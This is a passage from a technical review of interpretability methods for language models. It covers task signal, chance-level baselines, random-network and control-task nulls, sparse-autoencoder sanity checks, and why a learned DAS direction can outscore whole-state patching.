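In the third example, Li and colleagues trained the isolation-penalised version of DAS to find a city's language in Llama-3.1. The method reached an IIA of only 14.3% on held-out data, but it found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. They conclude that the subspace captures a few coarse language clusters but not language in general.

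A simpler explanation is that the patch has little effect. Copying the language of one English-speaking city into another should leave the answer unchanged, so a patch that does nothing would pass every such pair. It would also fail on every pair of cities with different languages, which is where this subspace mostly failed. The 98% is therefore no evidence that the subspace holds the language of even these cities. The logic example has the same problem in the group where "A and B" is true, because the answer is always "true" and any patch without an effect passes. The group where "A and B" is false does give evidence, because C varies within it and the patch has to change the answer when C differs. The group of prompts about the first three statements and the last also gives evidence, because most patches there have to change which person the model names.

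## Does the model give the method anything to find?

A good method will still score low if the network can't do the task, or if the measured output hardly responds to the change under study. Before comparing methods, researchers therefore need evidence that the network can do the task and that the change affects the measured output. This evidence can be called the task signal.

### Four checks before any method is judged

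Take the addition example again, with 17+25 as the base input and 30+47 as the counterfactual.

1. Run the model on the base inputs. It should answer 42.
2. Run it on the counterfactual inputs. It should answer 77. If it doesn't, the values copied from this run come from a failed computation, and a patch that transfers them perfectly may still count as a failure.
3. Exchange the whole input and see how far the output moves. Here that means comparing the gap between the logits for 42 and 77 on the two inputs.
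4. Compare that movement with its noise, meaning how much the average would vary with a different sample of pairs.

A model can pass the first two checks without passing the third. Its logit for 42 could be 0.05 higher than its logit for 77 on the base input and 0.05 lower on the counterfactual. The model would get both sums right, but the difference between the two logits would change by only 0.1.

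The second check doesn't always apply. MIB's counterfactual for the Mary and John sentence has no single right name, so the third check also has to cover what the second would have tested.

### What an accuracy filter keeps and discards

Mueller and colleagues published each model's accuracy on MIB's tasks. GPT-2 small scored 0.92 on indirect object identification and 0.06 on the simple multiple-choice questions. Picking one of the four letters at random would score about 0.25, so GPT-2 usually doesn't answer with any of the four. Comparing how well different methods find its multiple-choice circuit is therefore pointless.

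Arad and colleagues report that the 2025 shared task included only pairs of model and task in which the model reached at least 75% accuracy. This left one task for GPT-2 and five for Llama in the circuit track.

The threshold is fairly loose. On a four-choice test, a model that knows two thirds of the answers and guesses the rest will score 75% on average, and one in nine of its correct answers will be a lucky guess. If errors on the two inputs in a pair are independent, the model will get both right only 56% of the time. Some researchers choose easier tasks instead. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) studied addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers in four models whose accuracy ranged from 98.5% to 100%.

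MIB's variable track also drops individual examples that a network gets wrong. The high-level causal model always adds correctly, so if the network gets a sum wrong without any intervention, the mismatch would count against the proposed location even if the location were right.

Keeping only the examples a model answers correctly excludes its errors from the analysis. A network that sometimes drops a carry might answer 32 to 17+25, and the filter removes those cases. Researchers then can't distinguish two algorithms that differ only in the mistakes they predict. Different models also end up with different test questions, since a model with 75% accuracy keeps mostly the questions that are easy for it, while a model with 99% accuracy keeps nearly the full set. The discarded examples may be the most useful ones for learning why a model fails. Researchers can keep them by scoring right and wrong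 answers separately, or by checking whether a circuit reproduces the full model's answer, correct or not.

### Dividing by a small number

A weak task signal distorts scores that are ratios the most. Circuit faithfulness divides the preference that the circuit restores by *D*, the distance between the full model and the empty circuit. An error of 0.05 logits in the circuit's score shifts faithfulness by less than 0.02 when *D* is 3 logits, but by 0.5 when *D* is 0.1, which is enough to make a mediocre circuit look perfect.

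*D* is itself an estimate with its own error. If the two errors are independent, the standard deviation of faithfulness *f* is roughly

$$\mathrm{SD}(f)\approx\frac{1}{|D|}\sqrt{s_C^2+f^2 s_D^2}$$

where *s*<sub>C</sub> is the error in the restored preference and *s*<sub>D</sub> the error in *D*. (In practice the errors are related, because the empty circuit's score enters both.) Errors shrink with the square root of the number of examples, so if *D* is 30 times smaller, the same precision takes 900 times as many examples. Once *D* is about as small as its own error, even this formula fails. *D* may come out positive in one sample and negative in the next, and the score changes sign with it. Near-zero distances on single sentences probably also explain the scores of tens of thousands of percent that Miller and colleagues found when they took percentages sentence by sentence.

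*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) describes experiments that copied internal states between pairs of matched requests, one harmful and one not, and measured the change in the model's tendency to refuse. The experiments then measured what share of this change could be produced by patching only a small subspace. In OLMo-3, an open 7-billion-parameter model, the full patch shifted refusal by −0.083, about three and a half times the smallest effect the experiment could reliably detect. In Llama-3.1, the shifts went in both directions, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31. Llama was already refusing 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, so its refusals had little room to move.

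The shares were meaningless because the full effect, their denominator, was unsteady. The confidence interval for one comparison between shares ran from −2.3 to 4.9. Reblitz-Richardson calculated from the saved data that no practical number of extra examples would narrow it enough, and cancelled a planned rerun. More data would have measured the denominator more precisely without making it usable. The solution was to test the opposite change, removing harmful content instead of adding it.

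A rule fixed in advance makes it harder to report such a ratio just because it looks good. *Towards Reliable VLM Judges* (2026), which evaluates vision-language models used as graders, sets such a rule for a score computed only over active groups of test items. If there are fewer than ten active groups, the paper marks the score unstable and doesn't count it as evidence of causal sensitivity. If there are ten or more, it reports the score alongside the share of active groups and the unconditional score. The threshold of ten is arbitrary, but researchers studying circuits could similarly set a minimum *D* and report the raw change in logits next to every percentage.

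### Positive controls

A positive control is a case where the effect is known to be present. If a method misses it, we can't conclude much when the method finds nothing elsewhere. Planted circuits are positive controls for circuit-finding methods. Exact patching failed on MIB's planted circuits, so when it ranks a connection low in a natural model, that is weak evidence that the connection doesn't matter.

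But a control in one network doesn't show that the method works at a particular token in another. Reblitz-Richardson tested whether the direction for refusal in OLMo-3 lies inside a three-dimensional subspace for moral content, measuring the fraction of the direction's length that falls within the subspace at the last token before the model's reply. The control left out one known moral direction at a time and projected it onto the space that the others define. These directions scored only 0.40 to 0.47, below the 0.557 exceeded by the top 5% of random directions with the same overall pattern of variation as the model's states.

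A low score for refusal would have looked like evidence that refusal is separate from moral content, but known moral directions also scored low. Reblitz-Richardson says they scored below random directions, which is slightly too strong, because 0.557 is the 95th percentile for random directions and the note's rule of thumb puts a typical one at about 0.45. The known directions were still indistinguishable from random ones, so the test was useless there.

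The cause was that the model's states vary in few dimensions at this token. The participation ratio estimates how many:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

The λ<sub>i</sub> are the variances along the principal components. Ten equal variances give a ratio of 10, and one variance much larger than the others gives a ratio of about 1. At this token the ratio was 14.7, compared with between 40 and 63 in the text of the request. With so few effective dimensions, even an unrelated direction overlaps with a three-dimensional subspace by about √(3/14.7) ≈ 0.45.

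A low participation ratio doesn't prove that the method will fail. In GPT-OSS-20B, the ratio was also low at the equivalent token, but the known moral directions scored 0.53, above the threshold of 0.48, so the method could still detect them. Reblitz-Richardson therefore uses the positive control, not the participation ratio, to judge whether the method works.

Another outcome of the same intervention can also serve as a control. The patch had erratic effects on Llama's refusals but shifted its moral judgments consistently, which shows that the patch was working and the problem was in the refusal measure.

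All of this comes from one research programme, and each failure appeared in only one or two models. Reblitz-Richardson also points out that the note can list only failures that someone caught.

### How small an effect could the test have missed?

Even a working instrument can miss a small effect. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest one that a test would usually find. For an average over *n* independent examples with standard deviation σ, a test at the 95% level has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of

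$$\mathrm{MDE}\approx 2.8\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

When IIA is near 50%, σ is about 0.5. With the 50 test examples in MIB's simple multiple-choice task, the minimum detectable effect is about 20 percentage points, so a real 10-point improvement over a fixed baseline would often go undetected. With the 1,000 examples in the addition test set, the minimum detectable effect is about 4 points.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends stating this limit in the conclusion, for example "no overlap detectable above 0.10" instead of "no overlap". *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compares the effects of fine-tuning with the variation between repeated runs. It similarly treats any difference within that variation only as a non-detection, because every run might share a change that the comparison can't detect.

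Comparing two effects requires an interval for the difference between them, because checking each one against the minimum detectable effect can mislead. That minimum was 0.024 in the refusal experiment, so a patch with an effect of 0.028 would count as working and one with 0.020 as failing, although the two differ by only 0.008.

A null result can also come from intervening too late in the network. When Reblitz-Richardson patched Llama to remove harmful content, refusal changed by −0.12, −0.11 and −0.20 at layers 8, 12 and 14, but by only −0.014 at layer 16, apparently because the model had already computed whether to refuse.

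### The missing carry

Every standard method did poorly on MIB's carry variable, and neither a shortage of test examples nor an inability to add can explain this. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1 gets over 99% of these sums right. But the task signal here concerns the sum, not the carry, because replacing 17+25 with 30+47 changes the answer of any network that can add, however it computes the sum.

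A model can add two numbers without computing a carry. Baeumel and colleagues cite earlier work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, that found one pathway for the rough size of a sum and another for its last digit. If one pathway puts 17+25 between 38 and 47 and the other gives a last digit of 2, the answer must be 42. A network that works like this may have no carry for any method to find.

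Trying the same methods where a carry has to exist would help distinguish a variable that is absent from one the methods missed. *PLOT* includes a small recurrent network that adds two 4-bit binary numbers, starting from the lowest bit, and gets all 256 sums right. Its hidden state is the only link from one bit to the next, so that state must contain enough information to determine the carry. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) uses a language model that writes out its sums column by column. The text states the carry into each column, and the experimenters can change it while holding the rest of the arithmetic fixed before applying DAS. If a method failed on these cases, its failure to find a carry in Llama would be weak evidence that Llama has none. Success would be less informative, because neither case is much like a large model adding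 in a single pass. A closer control would be a copy of Llama trained, by InterpBench's method, to use a carry at a known site.

Evidence that the network uses a different algorithm would be stronger than another failed search for a carry. If a causal model with variables for a rough size and a last digit passed interchange interventions at the sites where the carry failed, that would be good reason to think the network doesn't use a carry there.

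Other experiments can suggest where to look. Baeumel and colleagues found groups of MLP neurons in Llama 3 that each control one digit of the answer. They took 347+231=578 as the base input and copied in the units group's activations from 347+415, where 7+5 carries. The answer should become 582 if the units group also passes on the carry, and 572 if it doesn't. The probability of 572 rose far more than that of 582, so the units group mostly changed the last digit without passing on the carry. They infer that separate mechanisms handle carries. But they had selected the neurons using only sums without carries, so they could easily have left out neurons that respond to carries.

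There is more reason to expect a carry in Gemma, because it writes its answer one digit at a time. The 4 of 42 depends on whether the ones digits carry, but Gemma doesn't need the 2 yet. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, Baeumel and colleagues found that just before the model writes the hundreds digit, a smaller group of neurons responds to the tens column for a few layers. They suggest this group may check for a carry. MIB tested the 2-billion-parameter version, so the finding is only suggestive for that model.

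Sutter and colleagues show that a high score doesn't settle whether the model gives the method anything to find. They confirmed that the rotations of ordinary DAS fail on Llama's carry. When they added a small linear step that can stretch and skew two of the rotated coordinates, the interventions worked well in many layers. But when they deleted the plane of those two coordinates from the model's state at the most successful layer, accuracy on addition only fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. About 45% of pairs of ones digits carry. If the plane had been the model's only record of the carry, and deleting it had made the model treat every sum as if it didn't carry, accuracy would have dropped to about 55%.

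The model may still use the plane a little. Deleting random planes left accuracy at 99.12%, with a spread of 0.13 points over ten trials, so deleting this plane lowered accuracy slightly more than chance would suggest. Sutter and colleagues also note that language models can compensate for deleted parts, so a small drop doesn't prove that the model never uses the plane. But Llama can clearly add almost perfectly without it, so the high intervention score is poor evidence that the earlier methods missed a carry in the model.

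## What would a method score by chance?

The chance level is the score that a method gets when it has found nothing. A failed interchange intervention rarely makes a model choose at random, so the chance level for a question with four possible answers need not be 25%. More often the patch has no effect and passes every pair for which the high-level causal model predicts no change, so the chance level depends on the share of such pairs.

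### Counting the pairs

Two crude patches give useful reference scores. One does nothing, and the other carries over the whole counterfactual answer. Both scores follow from the test pairs alone:

$$c_{\text{nothing}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b)=\mathcal{H}(b)\big],\qquad c_{\text{everything}}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,c)\in D}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{H}_{X\leftarrow X(c)}(b)=\mathcal{H}(c)\big]$$

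𝓗(*b*) and 𝓗(*c*) are the causal model's ordinary answers to the two inputs. The formulas assume that the network gives the same answers, which MIB ensures by dropping the examples the network gets wrong.

In MIB's city task, half of the pairs require a change and half don't, so a patch that does nothing scores about 50%. A patch that replaces everything the model stores about the city also scores about 50%, because it passes the pairs that require a change and fails most of the others. When Mueller and colleagues copied the whole state, the average was between 45% and 53%. For a city's country, the mask on SAE features averaged 49% in one model and 50% in the other, no better than a patch that does nothing.

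Mueller and colleagues describe the carry task's pairs inconsistently. Half of the pairs are random. According to the main text, the others "do not change the carry-the-one variable", but its example pairs 17+75, which carries, with 11+71, which doesn't. The appendix makes clear that these designed pairs always add or remove a carry, so a patch that does nothing fails all of them. On random pairs, it passes when both sums carry or neither does. If every digit is equally likely, 45% of sums carry, so the patch passes on 0.45² + 0.55² = 50.5% of random pairs. Its score for the whole task is then about 25%. If the main text's wording were right, that score would be about 75%, and every method in the benchmark would have scored below it.

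A patch that copies the whole answer does better on this task. In the example, 17+75 is 92 and 11+71 is 82, and the causal model also predicts 82 for 17+75 without its carry. If all the designed pairs follow this pattern, the patch passes them all without isolating a carry. It passes fewer than 1% of the random pairs, so its overall score is about 50%.

The table compares these reference scores with the averages over layers that Mueller and colleagues reported for Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1. All figures are percentages.

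| Variable | Patch does nothing | Patch copies everything | Whole-state patching | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute of a city | 50 | 50 | 45–53 | 57–75 |
| Carry | 25 | 50 | 29 (Gemma), 35 (Llama) | 31 (Gemma), 54 (Llama) |
| Position of the answer | 33 | 33 | 43–47 | 74–77 |
| Letter of the answer | 0 | 100 | 61–77 | 88–95 |

The multiple-choice figures come from the three kinds of counterfactual question. When only the letters change, the position stays the same, so a patch that does nothing passes that third of the position test. In the letter test, the correct output is always the counterfactual answer, so whole-state patching, which copies everything, could reach 100% at its best layer.

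To compare tasks with different chance levels, one can rescale a score *s* by its chance level *c*:

$$s_{\text{adj}}=\frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

DAS averaged 57% for a city's country in Gemma and 77% for the position in the simple multiple-choice questions. After rescaling, these scores become 14% and 66%, so the country result is much weaker than it appears from the raw score.

For Llama's carry, the rescaled DAS score is 39% if the reference is doing nothing and 8% if it is copying the answer. Even the best layer's 65% could be an average of 100% on the designed pairs and 30% on the random ones, where doing nothing scores 50.5%. Similarly, Mueller and colleagues found that the carry seemed to appear at the last token in Llama's middle layers on designed pairs, but the same methods failed completely on random pairs. They conclude that the methods had probably found the tens digit of the answer instead.

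### Random directions, random circuits and shuffled labels

Counting pairs gives the score of a patch that does nothing or too much, but not of a method that searches many possibilities and keeps the best. To measure what such a method would score by chance, researchers run it, or a random substitute for it, where there is nothing to find.

The simplest substitute is a random direction or circuit of the same size. In CausalGym, patching along a random direction had an average log odds ratio of only 0.01 to 0.05, depending on the model. A low score is expected because a random direction in a space of *n* dimensions captures on average 1/*n* of the squared difference between two states. Beating this baseline rules out little more than the possibility that any small disturbance would have the same effect. Directions drawn to match how the model's states vary are harder to beat. In Reblitz-Richardson's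 experiment on refusal, even known moral directions did not beat directions drawn this way.

For circuits, Mueller and colleagues gave every connection a random score between −1 and 1. Some real methods did no better than these random circuits on one metric but far better on the other. For indirect object identification in Qwen, plain attribution patching had a CPR of 0.26, against 0.28 for random circuits, but a CMD of 0.15 against 0.72 (lower is better). It evidently found connections that mattered but was often wrong about whether they helped or hurt. A random baseline also needs enough draws, since random scores have an expected AUROC of 0.5 but the reported figure for the planted circuit is 0.44.

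Shuffling the labels tests a different explanation, that the method would find a pattern in any labels. The researcher randomly reassigns the labels among the inputs, keeping the number of each label the same, and trains the method again. The new score comes from unequal classes and overfitting.

A plain shuffle also destroys links the researcher may not care about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The paper therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in its main analysis beat this control, by an average AUROC margin of 0.28 in Llama-3.1 and 0.26 in Qwen-2.5. In the carry task, the equivalent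 would be to shuffle labels only among sums with the same first number.

### Control tasks

A probe may also succeed by memorising. Suppose it has to label each word in a text as a noun, a verb and so on. It could learn that the vector for "walk" goes with "verb" without using anything the model has worked out about the sentence. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring this ability directly. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the recipe in two steps: assign a random label to every word in the vocabulary, then relabel the whole text accordingly, so that "walk" gets the same arbitrary label each time. The same kind of probe then learns the new labels, and

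$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective on part-of-speech labelling than small neural networks of similar accuracy, a difference that comparing accuracies alone would have missed.

Pimentel and colleagues (2020) object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* that the control differs from the real task in more than its randomness. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control it always has one label, so the best possible strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a case where selectivity was misleading. Its method, which probes a model by prompting it, scored 74% on the control task, only 20 points below its score on the real one. That would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's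 other tests suggested the opposite. The arbitrary labels depend on which word is present, and the model's states hold that information, so a high control score can come from the model as well as from the probe.

Arora and colleagues adapted the idea to interventions. They kept each CausalGym task's two classes of sentence but replaced the answers with unrelated words, so that "he" became "dog" and "she" became "give". No model should have a mechanism for this. They then subtracted each method's log odds ratio on the control from its ratio on the real task:

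| Method | Real task, 1 billion parameters | Selectivity | Real task, 6.9 billion | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference in means | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |

DAS loses about 70% to 75% of its score, and the others lose almost nothing. But the control could hardly have lowered the other methods' scores. A probe is trained to tell the two classes of sentence apart without using the answers, so it finds the same direction whether the answer is "he" or "dog". Only DAS trains on the answers and can learn a new direction for them. Its control score measures how strongly it can force an arbitrary output. Selectivity is therefore a reason not to treat the raw lead of DAS over the probe as evidence of a better explanation. It doesn't show that the direction DAS found for the real task is false, and subtracting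 the two scores doesn't isolate a true part.

### Places the information has not reached

Another null comes from the order in which a model processes text. Models such as Llama process it from left to right, so in 17+25 the state at 17 cannot depend on 25 and therefore can't hold the carry.

A probe at that token can still predict the carry fairly well. If the first number ends in 7, for example, seven of the ten possible last digits of the second number produce a carry. Guessing the likelier outcome for each last digit of the first number is right 75% of the time on average, whereas always guessing "no carry" is right 55% of the time. So a probe that reads the carry with 75% accuracy at the second number may be detecting only the last digit of the first. The researcher can run the same method at both tokens and compare the scores.

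Sites before the first difference between two inputs can be used to check the code. "The author near the senators" and "The authors near the senators" both begin with "The", and the model's states at that word are identical in every layer. Patching one into the other must therefore give exactly the do-nothing score. Any other result means the experiment has an error, such as a misaligned token.

### Networks with random weights

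A method that explains what a network has learned should give a different result for a network that has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, using maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a network's decision. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, all at once, in a cascade through the layers, or in one layer at a time, and compared the maps before and after. According to the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, did not depend on the weights. Their maps could look convincing because they followed the image.

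A method can also fail the test because of the images used. In an image with only one object, a good map and a meaningless one may both highlight that object. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test with images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version, in which a map had to pick out the right object.

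*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) extends this test to interpretability in general. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The paper's counterpart to the salmon is a BERT with random weights, which processes 300 film-review sentences. Many of the network's principal components correlate with whether a review is positive (p < 0.05), and a probe predicts this better than chance.

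The paper acknowledges that a standard correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations. The probe's success is harder to dismiss because it is real, but it doesn't show that the network computes sentiment. A random network scrambles its input without erasing it, so "gorgeous" and "dull" still produce different states, and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on *B* randomised networks as well. If *T*<sub>obs</sub> is the score on the trained network and *T*<sub>b</sub> the score on the *b*-th random one, then

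$$\hat p=\frac{1+\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbf{1}\left[T_b\ge T_{\text{obs}}\right]}{B+1}$$

The paper applies the test to three sets of probes, each time with 100 random networks:

- Probes for sentiment beat guessing by a wide margin in every layer of BERT, but in no layer was the trained network significantly better than the random ones. The advantage did grow in later layers.
- Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in BERT's middle layers.
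- Probes for the latitude and longitude of places explained about 45% of the variance from the word embeddings alone in a small Pythia model. Random layers on top of these embeddings reduced this to 38%, while trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the trained network was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones.

These results concern what training adds. As the paper points out, BERT's outer layers do contain information about parts of speech, much of it already present in the embeddings. The number of random networks also limits the test, because with 100 of them the smallest possible p-value is 0.0099. Testing all 12 layers at an overall 5% level with a Bonferroni correction requires a p-value below 0.0042, and therefore at least 239 random networks.

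Other nulls in the paper are narrower. Randomising only one block tests that block's contribution, and a partly trained checkpoint shows when a feature emerges. Another option is to rotate a layer's coordinates at random. DAS can undo the rotation but a mask on raw dimensions can't, so this would test whether those dimensions did well in MIB because they are special.

Interventions need such controls too. Arora and colleagues found that DAS produced some causal effect even in an untrained Pythia model.

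### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Researchers can also randomise part of the method instead of the network. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, after first testing SAEs on artificial data. They generated 100-dimensional states from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four SAE designs, each also with 3,200 features.

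When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no true features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for every input, recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. Given the frequencies in this dataset, the most common 7% to 9% of features account for 50% to 59% of all feature activity, which is partly why the other three designs could explain so much variance while recovering so few features.

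The ranking of designs may not generalize. Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench. Matryoshka SAEs came last, although the benchmark's creators had found that this design usually recovered features best. Training settings probably explain much of the disagreement.

For the comparison on real models, Korznikov and colleagues froze part of an SAE at random values and trained the rest. They froze the decoder in one version and the encoder in another. In the "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma-2.

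| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing, one feature | Causal editing (RAVEL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Chance level | 0 | 0.50 | about 0.50 |

Language-model descriptions of features were also about as accurate for soft-frozen SAEs (0.88) as for fully trained ones (0.90). Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the standard metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. They stress that they are criticising the metrics, not SAEs themselves.

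The claim that random baselines *match* trained SAEs rests mostly on the soft-frozen version, which is better described as a trained SAE with a restriction than as a random one. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a soft-frozen direction has practically no chance of reaching a given feature, but this doesn't rule out such partial matches.

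The fully frozen versions are fairer nulls if each metric is compared with the version that freezes the part it uses. Sparse probing uses only the encoder, and with a frozen encoder 0.14 of the trained SAE's 0.22 above chance remains. Causal editing uses the decoder, and with a frozen decoder only 0.05 of 0.22 remains. Training evidently matters much more for editing than for probing. Across all comparisons of trained and frozen SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues found a significant advantage for training in 30 of 30 cases for variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three runs per version.

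The editing results from a later layer of Gemma and from Llama-3 don't show whether trained SAEs are better than frozen ones, because none of the SAEs worked there. All of them, including the fully trained ones, scored between 0.48 and 0.53, and a patch that does nothing scores about 0.50.

The useful range of sparse probing scores is much narrower than it looks. In this layer, it runs from about 0.64 for a random encoder to about 0.72 for a trained one, so a gain of 0.02 from a new SAE is a quarter of that range.

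### Explanations that do worse than random

Some explanations only list the words that mattered to a model's answer. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, test such lists against random ones of the same length. Take the review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model calls positive with a score of 0.78. An explanation names "gorgeous" and "seductive". With the other words deleted, the score is 0.72, and with no text at all it is 0.50. The explanation therefore retains

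$$\frac{0.72-0.50}{0.78-0.50}\approx 0.79$$

of the signal. Basu and Chakraborty then repeat the calculation with 50 random sets of words. If the explanation beats 46 of them, its win rate is 92%, and a useless explanation should average about 50%.

Basu and Chakraborty tested seven language models on four English tasks, with explanations based on attention or on gradients. Of the 56 combinations, 18 had a win rate below 50%. Six of these were between 47% and 50%, which could be noise with 500 examples per task. Others were clearly worse than random. For GPT-2, gradient explanations won only 30% of comparisons on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. They found that the bad explanations often gave the highest importance to function words at the start of a sentence.

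A method that finds nothing would score 50%, so a score reliably below that points to a systematic error. Exact patching's AUROC of 0.28 on the planted circuit also points to one. A one-sided test for above-chance performance would not distinguish either result from finding nothing.

A method can get a high raw score without doing better than chance. In a related test on written reasoning, Basu and Chakraborty measured how much a model's answer suffered without the steps that an explanation named. One explanation for a Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 0.95 but beat random steps only 19% of the time, because removing almost any steps damaged the answer.

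The result also depends on how the experimenter removes the other words. For the smaller Llama-3.2, attention explanations on the sentence task won 86% of comparisons when the other words were deleted, but 43% when they were replaced with words from other examples. As with circuits, a chance level applies only to the ablation method used to measure it.

### Why beating chance is a low bar

With enough data, a method can score many standard deviations above chance and still show almost nothing about the model. At the embedding layer, before the network had computed anything, the probes for latitude and longitude were already about 100 standard deviations better than guessing. Significance measures only how sure we are that a score is above the null, so the size of the gap and the choice of null matter more.

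Comparison with a null also can't show which of several explanations is right if all of them beat it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls its own test "a low bar" for this reason and gives a minimal example. A network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Either unit alone reproduces every answer when the other is set to zero. Two different circuits therefore have perfect faithfulness, and no comparison with random networks can favour one over the other. Setting A to 1 when the input is 0 distinguishes them, because the network then outputs 1 while the circuit that contains only B predicts 0.

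Passing these tests still rules out explanations that have misled researchers. Counting the pairs shows that scoring 50% on a city's country is not a success, a control task shows that much of DAS's lead comes from training on the answers, and a random network shows how much of a probe's score comes from the words in the input. Most of these checks also take little compute. Counting the pairs doesn't require running the model, and the count alone casts doubt on the best evidence for a carry in Llama.

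## Can a method create the effect it reports?

Patching a learned part of a site's state often changes the output more than patching the whole state, even though the whole-state patch copies everything the site holds. On CausalGym, the single direction that DAS finds typically scores two to three times as high as the whole state. In 2024, Tigges and colleagues published a direction for sentiment that scored 109.8% on a scale where copying the whole state scores 100%.

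Copying only the relevant part of a state could legitimately have a larger effect than copying all of it, because other parts may work against the change under study. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared this explanation with the possibility that the excess arises because DAS is rewarded for larger effects, and found that the reward explains most of it.

### Why a part can exceed the whole

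Let Δ be the difference between the counterfactual state and the base state at a site, and let **w** be the gradient there of the log odds of the counterfactual answer over the base answer. If the output responds roughly linearly, whole-state patching changes the log odds by **w**·Δ. Patching along a direction **d** of length 1 moves the state by (**d**·Δ)**d**, so its effect is

$$e(\mathbf{d})=(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d})(\mathbf{d}\cdot\Delta)$$

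For any set of perpendicular directions that together span the space, these effects add up to the effect of the whole state:

$$\sum_i e(\mathbf{d}_i)=\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta$$

One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others, taken together, move the output back.

In a two-coordinate state with Δ = (1, 0) and **w** = (1, 1), the input changes only the first coordinate, but the output depends equally on both. Patching the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along the first coordinate, which contains the entire change. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and **w**, about (0.92, 0.38), has an effect of 1.31 × 0.92 ≈ 1.21. Patching along the direction perpendicular to that one has an effect of −0.21.

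Patching along the halfway direction has a larger effect because it also moves the state by 0.35 along the second coordinate, which has the same value for both inputs. Changing the input doesn't move the state along that coordinate, so the extra effect comes from the patch. This happens even though nothing in this example interferes with the variable.

If the angle between **w** and Δ is θ, the halfway direction is always the best one, and it exceeds the whole state by the factor

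$$\frac{e_{\max}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta}=\frac{1+\cos\theta}{2\cos\theta}$$

The factor is 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. At 90 degrees, whole-state patching has no effect, but patching along the halfway direction still has an effect equal to half the product of the lengths of **w** and Δ.

DAS has to use the same direction for every pair of inputs. Its average effect is

$$\mathbf{d}^{\top}M\,\mathbf{d},\qquad M=\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{w}\Delta^{\top}+\Delta\mathbf{w}^{\top}\big]$$

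The eigenvalues of *M* add up to the effect of whole-state patching, and the largest eigenvalue is the largest effect that patching any single direction can have. The network and the input pairs fix the range of possible single-direction effects before training starts, and the training objective determines where in that range a learned direction ends up. DAS usually trains with cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the probability of the counterfactual answer rises, so training pushes the direction toward the largest effect. Fitting a probe or taking a difference in means doesn't take the patch's effect into account, so neither method pushes the direction toward that maximum.

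### Changing only the objective

The output depends only on the final state of the last token, so patching that whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. This total effect gives a known reference. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS at this site on 90 tasks in 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. They changed the objective but kept the same random starting directions.

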